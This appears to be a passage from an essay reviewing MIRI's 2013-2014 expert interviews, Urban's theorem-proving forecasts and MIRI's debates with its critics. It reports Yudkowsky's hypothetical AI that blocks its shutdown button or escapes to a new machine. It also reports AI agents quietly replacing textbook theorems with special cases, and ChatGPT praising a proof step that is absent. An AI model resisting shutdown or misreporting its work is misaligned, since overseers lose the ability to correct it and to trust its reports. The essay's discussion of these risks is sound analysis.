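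*MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a theorem about the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). If *n* is prime, no prime that divides the *n*th Fibonacci number divides an earlier one. The human proof in Mizar takes 122 lines and uses induction, and the provers could not reproduce it. But the program for selecting premises picked out an older lemma, which states that the greatest common divisor of the *a*th and *b*th Fibonacci numbers is the Fibonacci number whose position is the greatest common divisor of *a* and *b*. If *n* is prime and *k* is smaller than *n*, their greatest common divisor is 1. The greatest common divisor of the *k*th and *n*th Fibonacci numbers is therefore the first Fibonacci number, which is 1, so they share no prime factor and the theorem follows.

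Each new proof also shows which facts were needed, so the program can learn from it, choose facts better and prove more. Urban said that such a program often learns more from a computer's proof than from a human one, because a step that is easy for people may be hopeless for a prover. His group later used the same loop of proving and learning inside the prover, to choose which intermediate result to work on next. The slides *Some Combinations of Machine Learning and Theorem Proving* (Urban, 2024) report that in 2019 this raised the number of Mizar problems solved in ten seconds each from 14,933 to 25,397, out of 57,880.

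### Eighty per cent on the same hardware

Urban ended the interview by predicting that within 20 years provers would find proofs for 80% of the Flyspeck lemmas and 80% of the Mizar ones, using the same versions of the libraries and "the same hardware and resources". The figures at the time were 47% and 40%. He called the prediction "concrete and refutable" and later offered to bet on it.

It is easy to think that he has already won, because his group has published two different kinds of percentage for Mizar:

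| What counts as a success | 2013 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer chooses the facts and has 420 seconds of processor time | 40.6% | 58.4% | no new figure |
| Any attempt counts, including those given the facts from the human proof, with no overall time limit | 56% | 75% | 80% |

The older results come from *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* (2013), and the rise to 80% from *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention* (2024). But Urban's forecast was about the stricter measure, in which nobody helps the computer. He confirmed this in an email that Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, posted in *Percentage of Mizar theorems solved* (2024). The bet falls due in 2034, and Urban wrote that "anybody can still bet me".

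The 58.4% result does not quite meet the hardware condition, because the provers used neural networks running on GPUs. Jakubův and colleagues admitted this but did not think it mattered much, and their tests support them. A version that used decision trees, which need no GPU, solved about 55.6% of a development sample, against 57.7% for the neural version. Training is a bigger problem, because the group ran its learning loop for months and collected over three million proofs, which might not count as "the same resources" on a strict reading.

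Urban's forecast for Mizar therefore remains open. Between 2013 and 2021, his group found proofs for about 30% of the lemmas that had been out of reach. To get to 80%, it must prove about half of the remaining lemmas, which are presumably harder. The Flyspeck half of the forecast is more difficult to judge. As evidence of progress there, the group cited TacticToe, which proved 69% of the library of a different proof system, HOL4, in two minutes per theorem. TacticToe also relied on procedures that experts had written by hand.

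Large language models might well pass 80% now, but that would not settle the bet, because they need far more computing power than Urban allowed and may have seen the proofs in training, a danger he stressed in his slides. He limited the hardware so that the forecast would measure progress in methods rather than faster hardware. This made it a fair test of his own field, but it also excluded the approach that has since made computers good at mathematics.

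### Textbooks

Urban made a less precise prediction in the same interview. He thought that within 20 years computers could learn to read most mathematical textbooks and translate them into a formal language, and said that "unless we are really lazy I believe it will mostly happen". Three obstacles had delayed this: there were few examples of the same mathematics in both ordinary and formal language, the formal libraries were too small to supply the background that textbooks leave out, and provers were too weak to fill gaps in the reasoning.

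In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026), he described doing much of this himself, with ordinary subscriptions to commercial AI systems. A coding agent, mostly running ChatGPT 5.2, wrote formal definitions and proofs for a standard topology textbook by James Munkres, ran a program that checked them, and corrected its errors. Whenever it stopped, a script prompted it to continue, between 1,000 and 2,000 times in all. In two weeks the agent wrote about 130,000 lines for about $100 in subscription fees, although Urban noted that paying by usage would have cost much more.

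The agent had the most trouble with a theorem in section 35 of the book, whose proof depends on ideas that Munkres introduces in section 43. It tried to avoid those ideas by writing out an infinite construction one term at a time, and reached the twelfth term before it went back and proved the missing background. The finished proof was more than 10,000 lines long.

That version still had gaps, but by April the book's general topology sections were finished in another system, Isabelle. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reported complete proofs of 806 results after 24 days of work, covering all 39 sections except the exercises. No person wrote any of the code, though people sometimes corrected the agents. The agents first outlined each proof and marked every step as unproved. They then ran Sledgehammer, which picks relevant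 facts from the library and passes them to automatic provers, and split up any step it could not prove. Sledgehammer is the kind of prover Urban had said was needed to fill the gaps, so his own line of research contributed to the result.

A checker confirms that a proof is valid, but not that the formal theorem means what the textbook says. The verification experts described this specification problem. Urban found that the models were at first "lazy" about matching the textbook and sometimes replaced a general theorem with a special case. At least one such special case seems to remain. Munkres states that the product of finitely many connected spaces is connected, but the formal version in Urban's list covers only two spaces. The general result follows by repeating the argument, though this part of the file doesn't mention that. When ChatGPT assessed the theorem, it still praised the "correct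 induction on finite products".

In 2014 Urban gave a 25-year estimate for such translation, which he now calls conservative. He thought it quite possible that most reasonably written textbooks and papers would be formalised in 2026, then added, "Or perhaps not". Formalising one complete textbook falls short of that, and topology is a favourable case because the libraries already contain much of the background. Still, the method arrived about eight years before the deadline he set in 2013, and the remaining work seems to need money and effort more than new ideas. Researchers have already moved beyond textbooks. *AIProver* (2026) is about formalising research mathematics automatically, and it cites a 2026 page from Anthropic called *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

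Computers have also gone further in producing new mathematics than Urban suggested they would. When Muehlhauser asked whether software might replace some research mathematicians within 20 years, Urban answered that mathematicians had no reason to fear AI, "at least at the moment", and complained about how little help computers gave them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that AI models, with varying amounts of human help, had solved over half of the research-level problems in a test called First Proof. In August, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported ten more advances by an unreleased OpenAI model, including solutions to three of Paul Erdős's problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told the magazine that such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

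### What a reader in 2014 could have concluded

A reader in 2014 might have believed that AGI would need 1,000 times more computation per dollar. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every 18 months, that increase would take 15 years. At Esmaeilzadeh's optimistic rate it would take about 33 years, and at his realistic rate about 53. The reader would naturally have concluded that AGI would come decades later than the old trend implied.

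A careful reader might have doubted this, because Esmaeilzadeh's rates applied only to adding general-purpose cores, and he had named GPUs as an alternative. He did not say in the interview that AI would be unusually well suited to GPUs. By 2013 researchers were already training their best image-recognition networks on them, so a specialist in neural networks could have told MIRI this, but MIRI interviewed hardly anyone from that field.

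Urban also expected slow progress. He thought provers would take 20 years to get from 40% to 80% on a fixed set of lemmas, and warned that AI predictions "often take longer than expected". Muehlhauser thought interviews like these justified only small changes of view, and he was right about the dates. Urban's description of the learning loop was more useful than his dates. Wherever a computer can check its own answers, it can produce its own training data, so there was good reason to expect AI to improve faster in mathematics and programming than in fields where people have to judge the results.

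## What MIRI did with the answers and why it stopped

Muehlhauser seldom asked his guests whether MIRI's plans made sense. Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei challenged those plans most directly, in a long meeting on 27 October 2013. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford.

In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Karnofsky asked Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky whether MIRI should concentrate on building a Friendly AI itself or on research that anyone could use. He also asked whether the technical problems MIRI had chosen would be useful for either purpose, and whether it was attracting the people whose help it most needed.

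### Does safety have to come first?

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky thought that developers had to design an AI for safety from the beginning, much as the verification experts advised for secure software. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in an AI's development somebody could add it. Building it in from the start would take the least technical work but far more outreach, because somebody would have to persuade the developers to do it. He also doubted that mathematicians, whom MIRI was recruiting, had the best skills for the job.

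Amodei asked about a hypothetical vision module from Google that works well, although nobody can say exactly how it classifies what it sees. He doubted that an AI containing this module would necessarily be dangerous, because a capable AI could learn the module's limits and allow for them. Yudkowsky conceded most of this. He was happy to put such a module into a Friendly AI if people understood its learning method and it only supplied beliefs about the world. He worried about the parts of an AI that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI itself.

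He argued that an AI that rewrites its own code might permanently distort its goals with any single change. Mistaken beliefs tend to get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions. But if a change alters a tenth of an AI's goals, the AI won't learn from any observation that the new goals are mistaken.

Yudkowsky also worried about a change of context. After a thousand successes in a row, the chance that the next trial fails can be put at about one in a thousand, but only if every trial is a draw from the same barrel. He imagined an AI whose goal is to make people smile. At first it does this by making them happy, and it passes ten thousand tests. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it covers the world with them and nobody is happy. The AI's goal is the same throughout, but the programmers had guessed it wrongly from its behaviour.

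Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. Steinhardt said that even a weak AI constantly encounters new situations, so one that relied on surface patterns would fail long before it became powerful. Amodei suggested that many potentially catastrophic AIs would break down early for similar reasons, so safety and competence would partly go together. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but thought an AI could work without being safe.

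They eventually agreed that it would make a difference if people could see inside an AI and understand its reasoning. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, this would be the reason. He was pessimistic because he thought developers look first for something that works and only then try to understand it. In the same discussion he said that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky made an exception for newer networks, which he thought were easier to inspect. He was wrong about which technology would succeed, but his account of developers' priorities has held up well, since the leading AI systems are now neural networks that their makers only partly understand.

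Yudkowsky's most concrete example in the discussion was an AI with a shutdown button. If the AI wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, because being shut down would mean a shorter stack. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks an input every thousand steps and halts if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this constrains the machine the AI runs on without changing the AI's motives, so the AI could put a hand in front of the button or build itself a new machine without one. Steinhardt agreed about the hand, but thought that researchers would have to solve several other problems first. MIRI listed a paper on the subject, *Corrigibility*, among its technical work for 2014.

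### Who should do the work

Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky had trained himself, and that it needed to become an academic field on the scale of string theory. Yudkowsky liked the idea but could not see how everybody could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody building an unsafe AGI five years earlier. He had also noticed that people who proposed designs for Friendly AI rarely attacked their own ideas the way computer-security experts do. Karnofsky thought this was because people did not yet take the subject seriously. Amodei pointed out that all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, so they could not show that academics would do badly once the subject was taken seriously.

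This part of the argument confused Muehlhauser, because he already saw engaging academics as a large part of his job. He and Karnofsky differed over which academics to engage. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people like Steinhardt's colleagues, who worked on AI itself. The interviews were an easy way to follow that advice, and most of them were still to come, but Muehlhauser rarely used them that way.

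They also disagreed about governments. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it fairly easy to get powerful people to act on a dangerous technology, and Yudkowsky thought it very hard. In 2023 MIRI changed course and began working towards an international agreement to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI. It expected policy and communications to matter more than research in its future work.

Late in the day Karnofsky remarked that they had not discussed whether MIRI's research agenda was a good one. They had touched on the Löbian obstacle, the subject of Fallenstein's interview, which affects an AI that changes itself only when it can prove the change is safe. Löb's theorem implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so the AI cannot show that a successor using the same system will reason reliably. Yudkowsky surprised Steinhardt by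 saying that this might not hinder real AI. He valued the problem because it was clear enough for other people to start work on.

MIRI's published summary lists twelve disagreements. Steinhardt drafted it, Yudkowsky rewrote the statements of his own views, and they dropped a couple of points because they could not agree on the wording. All three critics went on to work on AI safety. Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley.

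### Two conversations in January 2014

Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again on 16 January. In his summary in *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Karnofsky reported that they misunderstood each other for much of the document's first nine pages. He took "existential risk" to mean events that kill everyone more or less at once, while Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky included any future in which humanity falls far short of its potential.

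Once they had cleared this up, Muehlhauser suggested that they also disagreed about how much anyone can work out about the future, and Karnofsky called that their main disagreement. He said that people who tried to foresee where civilisation was going had a very bad record, while people who simply did something good had a very good one. This objection also applied to the interviews, which Muehlhauser was using partly to learn about the future. Even so, Karnofsky thought existential risk was probably neglected. When Yudkowsky asked how much money he would need to control before he funded work on it, Karnofsky said it was less than Good Ventures, the foundation GiveWell advised, already had.

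Five days later Steinhardt gave more practical advice, recorded in Steinhardt and Muehlhauser (2014). He suggested that MIRI open by talking about unacceptable errors in the autonomous systems people were coming to rely on, rather than its unusual views about superintelligence. He thought the best problem to offer academics was how to turn what people want from a system into a formal specification. The verification experts had found this hard too, and Steinhardt said few people worked on it because nobody saw a good approach. He did not expect decision theory, one of MIRI's main subjects, to be relevant.

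Muehlhauser agreed with much of this. He guessed that program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to fit a specification, might be more useful than decision theory. He imagined an AI whose central decision-making component was "just a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4" and formally verified, surrounded by unverified parts. This idea drew on Klein's work but was more optimistic than Klein, who hoped for one order of magnitude.

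MIRI's research changed less than Muehlhauser's opinions. Judging by their titles, none of its fourteen technical papers and reports from 2014 was about program synthesis, and several continued the work on decision theory and self-reference. Muehlhauser had given Steinhardt one reason for this. He said that he could recommend a wide range of topics himself, but that it might be hard to use Steinhardt's approach to draw researchers into the work Yudkowsky thought useful.

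### Ten theses for one update

In February 2014 Muehlhauser assessed how well the previous year's strategic work, including the first sixteen interviews, had met its five goals. MIRI had no quantitative measure of success, so he relied on his own impressions and a few conversations with people who followed MIRI closely. He was therefore largely evaluating his own work. The clearest success he found was that many of the interviews had built relationships with helpful experts. On the goal of learning new things, he wrote that the Esmaeilzadeh and Urban interviews had led to only small changes in views. The Esmaeilzadeh and Aaronson interviews did attract interest, each drawing about 13,500 unique page views, nearly as many as MIRI's most popular strategic post of the year.

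Muehlhauser thought the updates were small because researchers had already found most of the easy insights about superintelligence. He thought it might now take "10 PhD theses worth of work" to get one 2:1 update on an important question, such as when AGI will arrive. A 2:1 update doubles the odds, so someone who starts at 50% (odds of 1:1) moves to 67% (odds of 2:1).

The table shows the effect of weaker evidence. The ratios are illustrative except for 1.07, which is what each thesis would contribute if ten together made up one 2:1 update.

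| Likelihood ratio of one piece of evidence | 50% becomes | Independent pieces needed to equal one 2:1 update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 1 |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | about 7 |
| 1.07 | 51.7% | about 10 |
| 1.01 | 50.2% | about 70 |

At a ratio of 1.1 per interview, seven interviews would do as much as ten theses for perhaps thirty hours of staff time. That would be a very efficient use of time, and Muehlhauser's remark implies that he did not think interviews were that efficient. If a single interview is worth much less than a thesis, a ratio of 1.01 is more realistic. Even the entire series would then produce only one 2:1 update, and only if every interview addressed the same question and pointed the same way. The actual interviews covered dozens of questions, and not all the guests were independent.

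Muehlhauser also saw reason to continue because he thought that learning many facts about relevant fields probably improves one's intuitions, even if no single fact changes a particular belief. This is plausible, but it would be very hard to test, and the benefit would go mainly to the interviewer.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a cryptographer known for an early proposal for digital money, thought MIRI was neglecting strategy altogether. He argued the point on LessWrong around the beginning of September 2013, two months into the series, in the comments on his post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (Wei Dai, 2012). In the post, he had warned that even studying whether Friendly AI is feasible could be dangerous, because researchers might grow attached to the project or leave to build an AGI with what they had learned.

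Dai now asked why MIRI was promoting mathematics, which might speed up AGI, while making "almost no efforts" to interest people in strategy. Muehlhauser replied that he was writing strategic analyses and interviewing experts "mostly about strategic issues". Dai had missed these because he followed LessWrong more closely than MIRI's blog, and asked why Muehlhauser did not post them in both places. One post that Muehlhauser had copied to LessWrong had received eleven comments there and none on the blog. He had considered eleven a poor response, and he was also trying to start a discussion on the blog.

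They disagreed more deeply about how hard it was to write useful strategic work. In Dai's experience it was fairly easy to write strategic posts that readers liked. Muehlhauser thought that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of Dai's ideas, along with many others that nobody had written down. He had tried repeatedly to get those ideas written down. Paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster, he said, and paying people to interview them and write up the results had mostly failed unless he did the writing himself. Dai answered that this strengthened his case. If the insiders' knowledge was going to stay private, he argued, newcomers only had to catch up with what was public, and MIRI was wrong to discourage them by saying otherwise.

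Dai seems to have had the stronger argument. He also noticed that MIRI's 2013 plan had played down the value of the write-ups that Muehlhauser now called urgent, and Muehlhauser corrected the wording. One post with eleven comments is weak evidence that LessWrong would have produced good discussion, but posting the interviews there would have taken almost no effort. Readers might have raised some of the objections missing from Muehlhauser's gentler interviews, for example that dark silicon mattered less for neural networks.

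Muehlhauser's main defence was that technical research would itself answer strategic questions, such as how hard Friendly AI is and which parts of it MIRI could safely hand to outsiders. He compared it to starting a business, where at some point the founders learn more by building the product than by analysing further. When Dai asked what strategic information the workshops had produced, Muehlhauser answered, "Very little so far; we haven't been doing this for long."

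### Why the interviews stopped

By the following summer MIRI thought it had "tested and validated" its new focus on technical research. It had made progress on many technical problems, other groups had succeeded at outreach, and AI researchers were starting to ask what they could work on. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) announced that MIRI would finish a few strategic projects and then do less strategic work, leaving most of it to the Future of Humanity Institute and others. MIRI would put the money and time into technical research and recruiting people for it.

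Those are good reasons to think that the research was feasible and that people wanted it, but they do not address Steinhardt's doubt about whether it would help make an AI safe.

At about the same time, MIRI gave the interviews a lower priority. Its only explanation is one sentence in its review of 2014, published in March 2015, which cites "apparent diminishing returns". MIRI did not say which returns had diminished. The later verification experts had largely repeated the earlier ones, so Muehlhauser may have been learning less. He may also have been meeting fewer people who were likely to help. The word "apparent" suggests an impression rather than a measurement. Muehlhauser had proposed surveying the people MIRI hoped to influence, but the review mentions no such survey.

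The move towards technical work cannot fully explain why the interviews stopped, because MIRI chose it in April 2013 and began the interviews three months later. It probably did make the time they took harder to justify. Between 2013 and 2014, MIRI's strategic blog posts and analyses fell from 23 to 15 and its strategic papers and chapters from 12 to 5, while the interviews more than tripled. At four hours each, 54 interviews take more than five working weeks. In the same review, Muehlhauser wrote that recruitment had fallen short of his goals, mostly because MIRI lacked the staff to start new efforts, and that he wanted to free more of his own time for the research programme. He did not connect this with the interviews, but he conducted most of them.

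MIRI's change of leadership came about a year after the decision to stop the interviews and had nothing to do with it. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) announced in May that he was leaving for a research job at GiveWell, the organisation Karnofsky helped to run. He said he had a passion for research and had been reluctant to give it up when the board asked him to lead MIRI in 2011. Nate Soares, one of the two researchers MIRI had hired in April 2014, took over on 1 June. In his last newsletter as director (*June 2015 Newsletter*, 2015), Muehlhauser promised to keep supporting MIRI with money and advice.

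In 2015 MIRI was still willing to support strategic research if a donor paid for it specifically and it needed little management. On those terms it contributed articles to AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI. When asked on the Effective Altruism Forum which work on existential risk was most neglected, Soares named policy and international coordination.
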